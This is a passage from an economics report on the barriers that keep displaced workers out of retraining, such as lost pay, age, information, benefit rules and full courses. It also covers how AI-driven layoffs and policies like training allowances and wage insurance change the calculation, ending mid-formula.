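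If that is right, training is a poor investment for most people over 55 and for anyone who already has a trade, even when the state replaces their income. Jakob Roland Munch, one of Denmark's official economic advisers, disagrees with the general conclusion, arguing in DKNyt's *Økonomisk vismand* (2024) that the ministry relies on old research and that newer studies show that education for the unemployed works.

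When Folketinget, the Danish parliament, asked what would happen if the rate rose to 125% of unemployment benefit, the ministry predicted that more people would join and that spending would rise, partly because people in courses stay on benefits for longer. It expected skills to improve only in the longer run.

The 12-year figure may be too high for the 110% scheme. Danish colleges give trainees credit for what they already know, and 60% of those who completed a qualification under the scheme did so in less than a year, although most of these programmes normally take two to three years. A worker who gives up one year of pay needs far less time to earn it back than one who gives up three.

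## What else keeps displaced workers out of training?

In early 2021, unemployed people in Lower Austria could train for free while keeping their benefits, and those on courses of four months or more received about €4 a day extra. Places were available, and because the country was in lockdown, few people would have had to turn down a job to train. Yet Lehner and Schwarz (2026) report in *What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?* that in a group of 2,769 job seekers who got no special encouragement, only 11% started a course within a year.

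The researchers left out anyone already on a course, so the share who trained is somewhat higher than that. Hiring also recovered quickly once the lockdown ended, and lost pay probably kept some people from training. But on average the group spent about 14 of the next 36 months unemployed or in training, so many of them had time for a course.

Terms were even better in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium. Unemployed people who trained for a job on the official shortage list kept their benefits and did not have to look for work. They also got help with travel and child care, and a bonus of €350 to €2,000 if they finished. The courses still rarely filled up, according to *Closing the Mismatch* (Leduc and Tojerow, 2025).

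### Age

TAA participants who did not train were about six years older than those who did. Berk's survey figures can also be turned round to estimate the share of each age group that trained:

| Age of TAA participant | Share who trained |
|---|---|
| 40 or under | 78% |
| 41 to 50 | 72% |
| 51 to 60 | 62% |
| Over 60 | 35% |

The share falls slowly until 60 and then steeply. The slow decline before 60 is a little surprising, because a 57-year-old has far fewer years than a 45-year-old to earn back the cost. One likely reason is that TAA covered much of that cost. The table leaves out everyone who never joined TAA, so it provides little evidence about how age affects workers without such help.

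Age matters mainly because older workers have fewer years to earn back lost pay. At 4% interest, the hypothetical worker needs a raise of $1,850 a year to recover $25,200 in lost pay over 20 years, but a worker with ten working years left needs $3,110. If someone replaced all of the lost pay, the older worker would need a raise of only about $620 a year to cover the $5,000 of tuition and books, far less than the average gain in Ohio.

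Replacing income could therefore bring many workers in their fifties into training, but it would do much less for people who plan to stop working. Age is a separate barrier for them, and probably for many of the over-60s in the table.

### Going back to class

About 70% of TAA trainees were over 40, and many had not been in a classroom for decades. Weak schooling seems to have been a minor barrier, since participants with the least education were only slightly less likely to enrol. By the same calculation as for age, about 59% of those without a high-school diploma trained, compared with 66% of those whose education ended with high school. Only 1.5% of those who did not train blamed language or literacy problems, though some with such problems may have found it easier to tell an interviewer that they were not interested.

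Weak schooling seems to matter more after people enrol. Among people who completed a TAA-funded occupational course, 74% of those without a diploma said they had received a certificate, compared with at least 92% of everyone else. People without a diploma also took much longer to start an occupational course, perhaps because they had to catch up on school subjects first. The typical course leading to a high-school equivalency certificate lasted 12 months.

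Months spent on remedial study add to the lost income. If the invented worker needed a year to catch up and would have had a steady job by the second year, the extra year would cost up to $42,000 in pay. TAA offered up to 26 more weeks of income support for remedial study, about half of what such a worker would need.

Dislike of school, or a low opinion of the courses on offer, is harder to measure. Lehner and Schwarz tested something close to it by e-mailing about 8,000 other Austrian job seekers, chosen at random. Some received a description of the courses. Others also received a "voucher" for up to €15,000, but the courses were already free, and the voucher was meant only to show how much the training was worth.

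Enrolment rose by 2.0 percentage points with the plain e-mail and by 2.4 points with the voucher. The share who completed a course rose from 9.4% by 1.8 points with the e-mail and by 2.6 points with the voucher. The voucher may have persuaded a few people to take the courses more seriously, but about 87% of those who received it still did not enrol.

### What people know, and the rules on benefits

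A much larger test of information took place in the United States. In May 2009 the federal government urged states to write to people on unemployment insurance (UI) about going back to study. At least 40 states did, at different times, sending letters to more than 20 million people. The letters encouraged training, described Pell grants of up to $5,350 and explained where to get help. They also explained that claimants could study without losing their benefits.

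Barr and Turner (2017), in *A Letter and Encouragement*, compared claimants who were due a letter with similar claimants in other states or months. Among people aged 20 to 40, just under 10% would normally have enrolled within six months of their first payment. The letters raised that by about 4 percentage points, but the margin of error is wide, and the true effect could be as small as 2 points. In a second set of records, from audits of UI claims, enrollment rose by 2.5 points from a base of 7% to 8%. Displaced workers' applications for student aid also rose by about 10%.

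The letters barely changed the aid itself. About three-quarters of displaced workers who applied had already qualified for a Pell grant. Unemployed people who did not receive UI, and so got no letter, were no more likely to enrol, which makes it less likely that the letters happened to go out when more people were returning to college anyway.

Many claimants may have believed that studying would cost them their benefits, which would make lost income look larger than it was. For the invented worker, enrolling would actually add about $2,260 in benefits, cutting the cost of the year from $30,200 to $27,940. A worker who expected to lose the roughly $9,000 in benefits available during a job search would put the cost at $39,200. Recovering that over 20 years would seem to require a raise of about $2,880 a year, when about $2,060 would be enough. Correcting the mistake would lower the worker's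 estimate of the cost by more than twice as much as making tuition free.

The letters also went out while Congress was extending benefits to as many as 99 weeks in some states. Learning that benefits continue during study matters much more to someone with a year of payments ahead than to someone with 12 weeks. The recession had reduced the pay that students gave up, too. Both probably made the letters more effective than they would be in an ordinary year.

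Information has had less effect in Europe. Leduc and Tojerow's trial covered nearly 100,000 people in Wallonia who had recently lost or left work. A random half received an e-mail about the 121 shortage occupations and the generous terms for training. Enrolment rose by 0.36 percentage points, or about 6%, but only in general courses, not in training for a particular occupation. In a French trial that they describe, an invitation stressing the benefits of training more than doubled the number of people who called the training centre, but did not raise enrolment.

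The American letters came with more help. Staff at job centres and college aid offices were ready for the calls, and some states ran workshops on applying for aid. The letters may have worked partly because recipients then got help with the paperwork.

It is also unclear whether the American students were better off. They earned less than other claimants for at least 18 months, and after two to three years they showed no clear gain in pay, though the data can't rule one out. If the letters mostly drew in people with little to gain, their lack of information had been keeping them out of training that wasn't worthwhile.

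Some claimants are right to fear losing their unemployment benefits if they take a course, because most states still require them to look for work unless the state has approved the course. They may have to choose between finishing the course and keeping their benefits. The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, describes unemployment insurance and student aid as disconnected systems that offer no clear path into college.

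This rule keeps workers out of training by taking away income, so it makes little sense to treat it as an alternative to the lost-income explanation. Waiving the rule is cheap, but Wallonia waived it and still had empty places on its courses.

In Austria, the employment service sometimes refused to approve the course a job seeker wanted. Among survey respondents who had not enrolled, 23% of those who received no e-mail said this had happened to them, compared with about 33% of those who received the voucher. So some of the extra interest in training ended in a refusal. The e-mails helped most where job seekers had less effective caseworkers, presumably because those caseworkers had given them little information.

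### Children and transport

Few TAA participants gave personal or practical problems as a reason for not training. Berk found that 4.4% mentioned family issues, 3.3% their health and 1.1% transport. But these workers were 52 on average, and most of their children had probably grown up. A 32-year-old single parent would likely answer differently.

Practical problems may do more to stop people from finishing. In a Hamilton Project proposal, three researchers who studied federal training vouchers report that only 64% of voucher users who enrolled at a community college completed a course within three years. Fewer than 40% of people who trained with a voucher got any help with child care, transport, tools or uniforms. The researchers attribute some of the dropping out to this lack of help, which is plausible but hard to prove without a comparison group.

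These costs, too, are hard to separate from lost income. A parent needs child care for a job as well as for a course, but a job brings in a wage to pay for it. The hypothetical worker could earn $808 a week or draw $434 in benefits, and may be able to afford child care only on the wage. Help with child care would therefore serve largely the same purpose for this parent as help with income.

### Will there be a job at the end?

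According to D'Amico and Schochet, 37% of employed TAA trainees were working in the field they had trained for by the fourth year. These trainees earned $5,000 to $6,000 a year more than the others and worked six or seven more weeks. They may already have been more capable or luckier, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

As a rough example, suppose a course raises pay by $5,500 a year if it leads to a job in the field and by nothing otherwise. With a 37% chance of success, the average gain is about $2,040 a year, slightly less than the $2,220 our hypothetical worker needs to break even over 20 years. With a 50% chance, the average gain is $2,750, which is more than enough. More than half of trainees in health-care practitioner courses, production and transport found work in their field, so the choice of course can determine whether training is worth the lost pay.

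Even a course that pays off on average can be a bad risk for a family without savings. At a 50% chance of success, the worker gains about $7,200 on average, but half the time loses the whole $30,200. That loss is about 5% of what the $42,000 job would pay over 20 years, allowing for interest. Someone who can borrow against future earnings might reasonably take that risk. A family that can't borrow has to absorb the loss within a year or so, and may fall behind on the mortgage before it knows whether the course has worked. Income support that trainees don't have to repay reduces their loss if the course fails, whereas a loan leaves them in debt.

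Some people doubt that the job they would train for would be any good. In the Austrian trial, a third group received the e-mail, the voucher and a list of the occupations with the most vacancies. The list cancelled out the gain, leaving enrolment almost the same as with no message. Lehner and Schwarz think that many job seekers, especially those with better prospects, found the listed jobs unattractive. A displaced worker used to good pay may well react the same way to an offer of training for a job with many vacancies.

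### Full classes

Colleges can run out of places just when workers would give up the least income by studying. In 2009 and 2010, some TAA students were put on waiting lists. TAA also had trouble keeping up as the number of layoff petitions the government approved rose from about 350 a quarter to more than 700. Officials took about a year and a half to bring decision times back to near normal.

Places cannot have been short everywhere. Barr and Turner estimate that the letters alone brought in at least half a million extra students during the same slump, and the colleges found room for them. The shortage was probably worst in the courses with the best prospects. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) cites research on community colleges that held admission lotteries in fields such as nursing because they had more applicants than places. The winners saw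 high returns. Giving workers an income would not help those who lose such a lottery unless the program also paid for more teachers.

Waiting also uses up the money workers need during the course. Most TAA-funded courses started in January, August or September. Someone laid off at the start of February would use up a standard 26 weeks of UI before an August class began. TAA trainees who enrolled within 13 weeks of claiming UI worked and earned more in the fourth year than those who waited a year or longer, though people who enrol quickly may be better organised or have clearer plans.

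### Training for a particular industry

Some American programmes tackle several of these barriers at once. They choose an industry with good jobs and local vacancies, test applicants before admitting them, teach the skills employers ask for, and help with job-hunting and practical problems. Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised evaluations of these sector-based programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. Each used a lottery to decide which suitable applicants got a place.

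| Programme | Trainees and courses | Earnings gain in second year | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | Low-income adults; computing, health care, manufacturing, transport and environmental clean-up | 14% | 11% in years five to six |
| Three earlier programmes | Low-income adults; computer repair, health care, construction and manufacturing | 29% | No later figure |
| Year Up | Ages 18 to 24; six months of classes, then six months with an employer | 39% | 34% in year five |
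| Project QUEST | Mostly Hispanic women; health-care courses of one to three years | Many still studying | 15% in year eleven |

Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports an earnings gain of $5,726, or 20%, in the ninth year and $4,616 in the eleventh. These results are better than those of most public training.

The programmes worked mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. Two years after the WorkAdvance lottery, more than twice as many winners as losers were working in the industries the programme trained people for. That suggests ordinary training disappoints partly because courses have poor links with employers. But employer links don't guarantee success. St. Nick's Alliance, a WorkAdvance provider in New York, had little effect on earnings.

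Lost income would matter much less if a displaced worker could expect a 14% gain in pay. On the invented worker's $42,000 job, that is $5,880 a year, which would repay a year of study in about six years, compared with about 13½ years for a 7% gain. The shorter payback would make training worthwhile for many people in their mid-fifties. Many of the courses also last six months or less, which reduces the lost pay.

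These programmes provide weaker evidence of how many people would enrol, because everyone in the trials had already applied and met the entry requirements, which included passing a drug test at some sites and having a high-school diploma at others. Except in Project QUEST, most had no job when they joined, so they had little pay to give up. At the four WorkAdvance sites, the offer of a place raised the share of applicants who got any education or training by 21 to 27 percentage points, but nobody counted the people who never applied.

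Most participants were also low-paid workers without a college degree, and three-quarters were Black or Hispanic. According to the Hamilton Project proposal, training has usually done less for displaced workers than for disadvantaged adults. For someone who lost a well-paid factory job after 15 years, a six-month course may not lead to a job that pays as much.

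## How does rapid displacement by AI change the calculation?

If AI displaced many workers at once, the pay they gave up to study would probably become a smaller barrier to retraining, because they would have few other jobs to take. Shortages of cash, college places and suitable jobs would probably become larger barriers. So far, though, the job losses that employers blame on AI are small, and forecasts of the pace of displacement differ widely.

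### How many jobs AI has cost so far

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November and 692,510 in the year to date, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of this year's, about a fifth of the year's total (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, a Chinese summary of the same report).

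That is about 155,000 a year, or some 6% of the roughly 2.5 million workers displaced annually. Announced cuts can also take years to happen. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of the people affected still have years of work ahead. Employers also choose which reason to give, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales. On the other hand, announcements leave out the jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave.

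Monthly counts of AI-related layoffs vary too much to show a trend. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted only about 1,200 in October and 208,000 since May 2023. Challenger's November count was more than 16 times its own October count. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm noticed that consumer-goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI for layoffs.

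Unemployment data show little sign of mass displacement by AI. The national rate was 4.1% in October. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Yale's Budget Lab reached a similar result in April, according to workforceintel's *Google moves upstream into workforce pipelines*. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes conflicting studies, including one in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations.

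Young people are the most likely exception. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that a Stanford study from August found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. If this is because employers have stopped hiring beginners, most of those affected are not displaced workers, so a scheme that replaces part of a lost wage would not help them.

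The future pace of displacement is much less certain than its present level. Goldman's economists think AI could displace one in 11 workers, and find that companies have usually saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Job losses that look slow now could therefore arrive together in the next recession.

### What changes for the worker

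The workers most exposed to AI tend to be older, better educated and better paid, according to Anthropic, so they may have more pay to lose while studying. Suppose an office worker loses an $80,000 job, could expect the next one to pay $64,000, and would hold it for 60% of the coming year. The worker's forgone earnings would be $38,400, but the raise needed to break even would be about 5%, the same as for the median earner discussed earlier.

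Cash is a bigger problem for the office worker. Unemployment insurance that replaced 43% of the old wage would pay about $17,200 over 26 weeks. In Mississippi, where the weekly maximum is $235, the worker would get $6,110, about 15% of what the old job paid over the same period.

Now suppose AI has reduced the number of office jobs. The worker would find work for only 30% of the year, and competition from other laid-off people would lower the pay to $50,000 a year. Forgone earnings fall to $15,000. With $5,000 for tuition and books, the total cost is $20,000 instead of $43,400.

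Rapid displacement makes training cost the worker much less but leaves them with less to live on, so the obstacle becomes a lack of cash rather than the cost of studying. Someone who expects to find a job in five months can live on unemployment insurance (UI) until then, but someone who expects to wait eight months runs out of benefits after six and then has no income, whether or not they enrol.

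There are early signs that job searches are getting longer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's research found workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. At the $64,000 wage, five more weeks of searching would reduce the office worker's forgone earnings by about $6,200, but the family would still have to find that money elsewhere.

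AI could also shorten the time over which a new skill pays. The table gives the first-year raise that the original invented worker, with the $42,000 job, would need to break even over 20 years at 4% interest:

| Share of the skill's value lost each year | Worker would otherwise be employed 60% of the year | Worker would otherwise be employed 30% of the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,220 | $1,300 |
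| 10% | $4,480 | $2,610 |
| 20% | $7,290 | $4,250 |

The same numbers apply, on average, if the skill keeps its value but the worker has a 10% or 20% chance each year of losing the new job to AI as well.

If the available work halves and the new skill loses 10% of its value a year, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the raise a worker needs for retraining to pay off increases slightly, from $2,220 to $2,610. If the skill loses 20% a year, even a worker with poor prospects needs a raise of about 10%, more than the 7% that Ohio's displaced students gained. Nobody knows how quickly the skills taught in current courses will lose value. A bookkeeping course might lose its value within a few years, while a nursing course might keep it for decades.

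AI might also make learning harder. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models workers who build their ability to adapt by searching, diagnosing and experimenting. If AI does those things for them, they practise less, and beyond a tipping point they stay stuck in old routines even after the AI is gone. This would add to the non-financial barriers to study. The effect is a mathematical possibility without data behind it, and it would take years to appear.

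### Do workers from exposed jobs gain from training?

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses government records of WIOA training between 2012 and 2024. It compares each trainee with a similar person who went to a job centre but received only help with job-hunting.

In the newest version of the paper, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 a quarter more than their matches before 2020, and about $3,000 more in 2022 to 2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. The economists attribute the larger gain among highly exposed trainees mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

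A gain of $3,000 a quarter would repay the hypothetical worker's $30,200 in under three years, and a gain of $1,000 a quarter would do so in about nine. Both are much faster than the 13½ years it would take with a 7% raise, but there are several reasons to expect smaller gains.

The study's earnings records stop three quarters after people leave the programme, so they cannot show whether the gain lasts or fades, as TAA gains did within ten years. The records also leave out the quarters during training, so the study cannot count the pay trainees gave up or show whether the course was worth it.

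According to the first version of the paper, from August 2025, only about 109,000 of some 1.67 million training spells had complete records, largely because many local offices do not report occupations. Hyman and colleagues matched people exactly on the year they left the programme, their broad occupation and its level of AI exposure, and approximately on age, sex, education and location. The main analysis covers only people with earnings in every quarter observed, though including the others barely changed the result. Earnings before training were similar in both groups, which supports the comparison. But caseworkers decided who got training, and they may have picked the people most likely to do well.

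The earlier version also linked the best returns to the years when employers were most short of staff. If training pays because short-staffed employers are willing to consider someone with a new certificate, it will pay less when thousands of laid-off office workers apply for the same jobs.

In that version, trainees aiming for AI-intensive jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than highly exposed trainees in general. Still, between 25% and 40% of occupations counted as "AI retrainable", meaning their workers earned more by moving into more AI-intensive work. Former paralegals did especially well.

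Most of the trainees in this study did not lose their jobs to AI. Karen Ni, one of the study's economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that they could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing. The trainees earned about $40,000 a year on average, so the study provides little evidence about an analyst earning $80,000.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a gloomier conclusion from the same programme. Jacobs is the Oxford student whose doubts about retraining appeared earlier. The two researchers examined 23 million periods of participation, but only about 1% had the pay and occupation records needed to calculate a score from −1 to 1. Half of the score is the change in the person's pay, and the other half is the change in how routine their work is, split equally between mental and manual tasks.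 Zero means no change, and the median score was 0.01.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees and matched job seekers | Participants of all kinds, about 5% of whom trained |
| Main comparison | Trainee's pay against the match's pay | Person's pay and tasks before and after |
| Measure of technology | How many tasks AI could do | How routine the job is |
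| Follow-up | Three quarters | Four quarters |

The two findings are compatible because someone can earn more than a similar person who did not train and still do equally routine work. Of the WIOA participants with adequate records, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones.

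Some of the pay rise would have happened without training, because people often start a course just after a period of unusually low earnings. Before training, trainees had earned about half as much as other participants. Jacobs and Canedy also had to exclude people with no recorded job after training, which makes the outcomes look better than they were. Hyman and colleagues' matched comparison is the better guide to whether training raises pay.

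We can't tell from either measure which jobs are safe. Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work because earlier computers replaced it, and they note that moving to less routine work can increase exposure to AI. Truck driving was the most common job after training, held by 16% of trainees. It has little in common with the office work that chatbots do, but self-driving trucks may threaten it.

### What workers have to fall back on

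Savings are the most direct protection against a shortage of cash. Manning and Aguirre built an index of how well workers in 356 US occupations could cope with losing their jobs. It combines workers' readily available savings minus debts, their age, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, and how densely populated their area is.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-median score. These are mostly managers, professionals and technical staff. Another 6.1 million, largely in clerical and administrative jobs, are in occupations with scores in the lowest quarter. This second group makes up about 4% of the workforce and is most concentrated in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West.

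Public training already reaches people in similar jobs. In the first version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, trainees most often came from the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, cashier and office clerk jobs. Replacing lost income probably matters most for these workers, because they can't wait long for a job or pay rent from savings during a course.

The better-off group has the money to study but might use it for something else. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people look for work longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage. In another study, lump sums helped people hold on to permanent jobs later, and the effect was twice as large for those short of cash. Danish households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. These results show that cash helps people after a layoff, but they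 measure job-hunting, job security and spending, so they do not show that people would use the money to retrain.

The index describes occupations, but workers' circumstances vary within each one. A well-paid manager with two children in college may have less money to spare than a clerk whose husband has a steady job.

### Why speed matters

Colleges cannot double their teaching staff in a few months. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses a mathematical model to ask what happens if the final amount of automation stays the same and only its speed changes. It works as follows:

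1. AI eventually takes over work equal to 35% of the workforce, and has already done 10% of that at the start. On the slower path it takes 14.6 years to get from 10% to 90% of the final amount. On the faster path it takes 4.4 years.
2. Layoffs peak halfway through. In the peak year, about 2.6% of the workforce loses its job on the slower path and 8.75% on the faster one.
3. Displaced workers join a queue for training or some other route to a new job. If U people are waiting and the system can handle at most Z a year, the number who get through in a year is Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)).
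4. While the queue is short, a worker gets through in about nine and a half months on average. As it grows, each person waits longer. Workers who do find new jobs also arrive in a rush, which pushes down pay in the sector hiring them.
5. Workers keep comparing the value of waiting with what they could have outside the labour force, such as disability benefits, early retirement or free time. When the second is higher, they leave for good.

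If the queue holds about 2.4 years' worth of the system's capacity, the formula implies an average wait of about two and a half years. Workers lose income during that time because they have no job until the wait is over, whereas the forgone earnings discussed so far come from giving up a job to study. Paying workers would not shorten the wait.

With the model's reference capacity, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path and 26% on the faster one. Halving the capacity raises these shares to 24% and 45%. Each additional layoff at the peak of the slower path delays everyone else, at a cost to them equal to 1.29 years of average earnings. Doubling the capacity cuts that cost to 0.31 years.

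Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% in total for society to break even on the faster path, counting the value of free time to people who leave work, or by 12% counting output alone. Estimates of the gain based on OECD research range from about 4% to 9%. Even counting free time, then, the faster path is worth it only if the actual gain is near the top of that range.

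Levy Yeyati set the 8% to match the share of workers in a 2024 government survey who had left the labour force after displacement. The 26% depends on several guesses, including the system's capacity, which he did not estimate from data. He also assumed 35% automation, more than three times Goldman's one in 11. With 25%, the break-even gain falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. The model is more useful for showing how a queue turns rapid displacement into permanent job loss than for predicting how many people would leave the labour force.

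The model's capacity also includes much more than classrooms. Its reference value is 2.6% of the workforce, or about 3.8 million people a year, roughly a hundred times the 37,119 displaced workers WIOA trained in the 2024 programme year. Most of those 3.8 million people would have to find work without any public training, so the bottleneck in the model is as much a shortage of jobs as a shortage of courses.

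Income support would have mixed effects in such a queue. Levy Yeyati cites research on longer unemployment insurance during the last big recession, which found that ten more weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance of leaving the labour force from 9.3% to about 8.8% and had little effect on finding a job. With an income, some people would therefore keep waiting instead of giving up. They would be better off, but they would make the queue longer for everybody else, and because the system has limited capacity, the number who got through each year would hardly change.

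The model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) centers on displaced workers' shortage of cash. These workers take a long time to move to new jobs and can borrow only a little. A company deciding whether to automate weighs the cost against later savings, discounted at the market interest rate. It ignores that its former workers lose income just when they can borrow little.

An invented example shows why this leads to too much automation. Suppose automating a task costs a worker $10,000 this year but leaves them $11,000 better off next year. A worker who can borrow at 4% comes out ahead, but one who can't borrow may fall behind on the rent and would have preferred the automation to come later.

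In one model, slowing automation to the best speed would raise welfare by an estimated 4%, and slowing it would still bring important gains if the government provided generous social insurance. Displaced workers' lack of cash is a reason to slow automation in this model, as well as a barrier to retraining. Paying these workers would ease the problem without fully solving it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find another reason for excess automation that would remain even if everyone could borrow. Laid-off workers spend less, so every company sells less, but the company that laid them off bears only a small part of that loss. Retraining that gets people back into paid work restores some of the spending. In their example, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. If retraining doubled that to 60%, the demand lost per layoff would fall by about 43%, and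 in competitive industries the excess automation would typically shrink in proportion but not disappear.

More training could speed up the layoffs, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*. As people leave an occupation to retrain, the remaining workers become scarcer and more expensive, so employers automate sooner. Seyed Morteza Emadi, an operations researcher at the University of North Carolina, calls this the "capacity-adoption paradox".

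In Emadi's model, extra retraining capacity fails to help as intended only if displaced workers all need the same kind of retraining, the technology is good enough that a small rise in wages leads companies to use it, and there are already too few people doing the work by hand.

The last condition will rarely hold for workers who have already been laid off. When an insurer cuts half its claims clerks, too many clerks are looking for work, and retraining some of them reduces competition for the rest. The paradox applies better to people who leave shrinking occupations before they are laid off, so it is a warning about schemes for workers who still have jobs. Emadi has not yet tested it against actual layoffs.

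### When places or jobs become the main barrier

A stipend can get more people into training only while courses have empty seats. Once a course is full, a stipend changes who gets in or lengthens the waiting list.

How soon that happens depends on the pace of layoffs and the share of workers who enrol. The table uses a workforce of 145 million, as implied by Manning and Aguirre's figures. Its enrolment rates are one in ten, roughly the share of Ohio's long-tenured displaced workers who later enrolled, and 37%, the share of TAA-eligible workers who started a course within a year. The two- and ten-year periods over which it spreads Goldman's estimate are illustrative assumptions.

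| Pace of AI displacement | Workers displaced a year | Students if one in ten enrols | Students if 37% enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' announcements in 2026 | 155,000 | 16,000 | 57,000 |
| One in 11 workers over ten years | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 490,000 |
| Levy Yeyati's slower path, peak year | 3.8 million | 380,000 | 1.4 million |
| One in 11 workers in a two-year recession | 6.6 million | 660,000 | 2.4 million |
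| Levy Yeyati's faster path, peak year | 12.7 million | 1.3 million | 4.7 million |

US colleges took in at least half a million extra students during the slump of 2009 and 2010, though some courses had waiting lists. At this year's pace of displacement, colleges nationally have enough places for displaced workers. If one in 11 workers lost their jobs over a decade, there would probably be enough places even with generous income support, except in popular courses such as nursing. If the same losses came in a two-year recession, colleges might run short even without stipends, and paying people to enrol would mostly lengthen waiting lists.

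A shortage of jobs may not stop people from enrolling, but it makes retraining less likely to pay off. In the earlier example, a course raises pay by $5,500 a year only if it leads to a job in its field. Suppose the worker would be employed for just 30% of the year without the course. If the skill keeps its value for 20 years, the course pays off if the chance of getting such a job is at least 24%. If the skill keeps its value for only five years, the chance must be at least 72%.

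At the 37% rate found among TAA trainees, the 20-year skill is a good investment and the five-year skill is a bad one. A stipend that replaced all the lost pay would lower the worker's break-even rate for the five-year skill from 72% to 20%, so enrolling would make sense. Lost income was what kept this worker out, but removing that barrier would mean spending a total of $17,600 on a course worth about $9,000. Below a 20% chance, enrolling isn't worthwhile for the worker even with a full stipend, and the lack of jobs becomes the main barrier.

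New jobs may not suit the people who need them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that data-centre construction has created about 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend, well over the number of layoffs Goldman links to AI. Emadi thinks plumbers could move into that work fairly easily. But a 50-year-old claims clerk would need a long apprenticeship, and the building boom might end before the clerk finished it.

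Both shortages could appear in one town long before they appear in national figures. Ohio employers announced 15,790 job cuts of all kinds in November, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If one in ten of those workers applied to a nearby college, colleges would have almost 1,600 more applicants, possibly within a few months and for the same few courses.

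## Which policies would follow, and what would they cost?

The hypothetical worker in the earlier examples would need an allowance of about two-thirds of their old wage to study for a year without losing income. Paying this allowance and tuition for 100,000 people would cost the US government roughly $3 billion.

Wage insurance covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one, so it rewards going back to work soon. The best US study found that it saved the government more than it cost. But it also increases the income workers give up by spending a year in a classroom, so a government that wants more retraining might choose a different policy from one that only wants displaced workers to recover their income.

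### Matching the policy to the barrier

| Policy | What it does for the invented worker | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for trainees only | Lowers the price of study and provides cash | Weak courses, full classes |
| Higher or longer UI | Provides cash, but lowers the price of study only a little unless benefits outlast a job search | Most of the lost pay |
| Tuition grant | Removes up to $5,000 of a $30,200 cost | Rent, food and lost pay |
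| Paid training with an employer, or an apprenticeship | Keeps a wage coming in | The need for an employer with a vacancy |
| Wage insurance | Tops up a lower-paid new job | All the costs of study, and it adds to them |

Higher unemployment insurance (UI) benefits would mainly help workers cover living expenses during training, and would do little to lower the cost of training compared with job searching. If benefits rose from 43% to 60% of the old wage, a worker would have about $4,500 more to live on during 26 weeks of training. But a job seeker would also get the higher rate, for about 21 weeks, so training would become only about $860 cheaper by comparison.

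Paid training with an employer seems the simplest answer to lost income, because the worker gives up little or no pay, but places are hard to find. An employer needs a vacancy and must be willing to train a beginner, which is less likely when many companies are cutting staff. A subsidy can help. If the government paid half of a $42,000 wage for six months, 100,000 places would cost about $1.05 billion, roughly a third of the cost of a year's study on two-thirds pay. Some of that money would go to employers who would have hired the same people anyway.

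None of these policies covers health insurance unless Congress adds it. Edwards (2026) calls health insurance the main obstacle to any programme supporting the long-term unemployed. People who lose a job-based plan can keep it for a time under a law called COBRA, but must pay the former employer's share as well as their own. In Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's calculation, lost job benefits made up about 30% of the cost of two years' study. An allowance that replaces 65% of wages but not health cover therefore replaces considerably less than 65% of what the old job provided.

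### How wage insurance rewards a quick return to work

The US version of wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Congress started it as a pilot in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009 for workers aged 50 and over, as an alternative to training. It paid half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Between 2009 and 2021, just over 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each.

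While the payments last, a worker's yearly income is

w + ½ × (w₀ − w)

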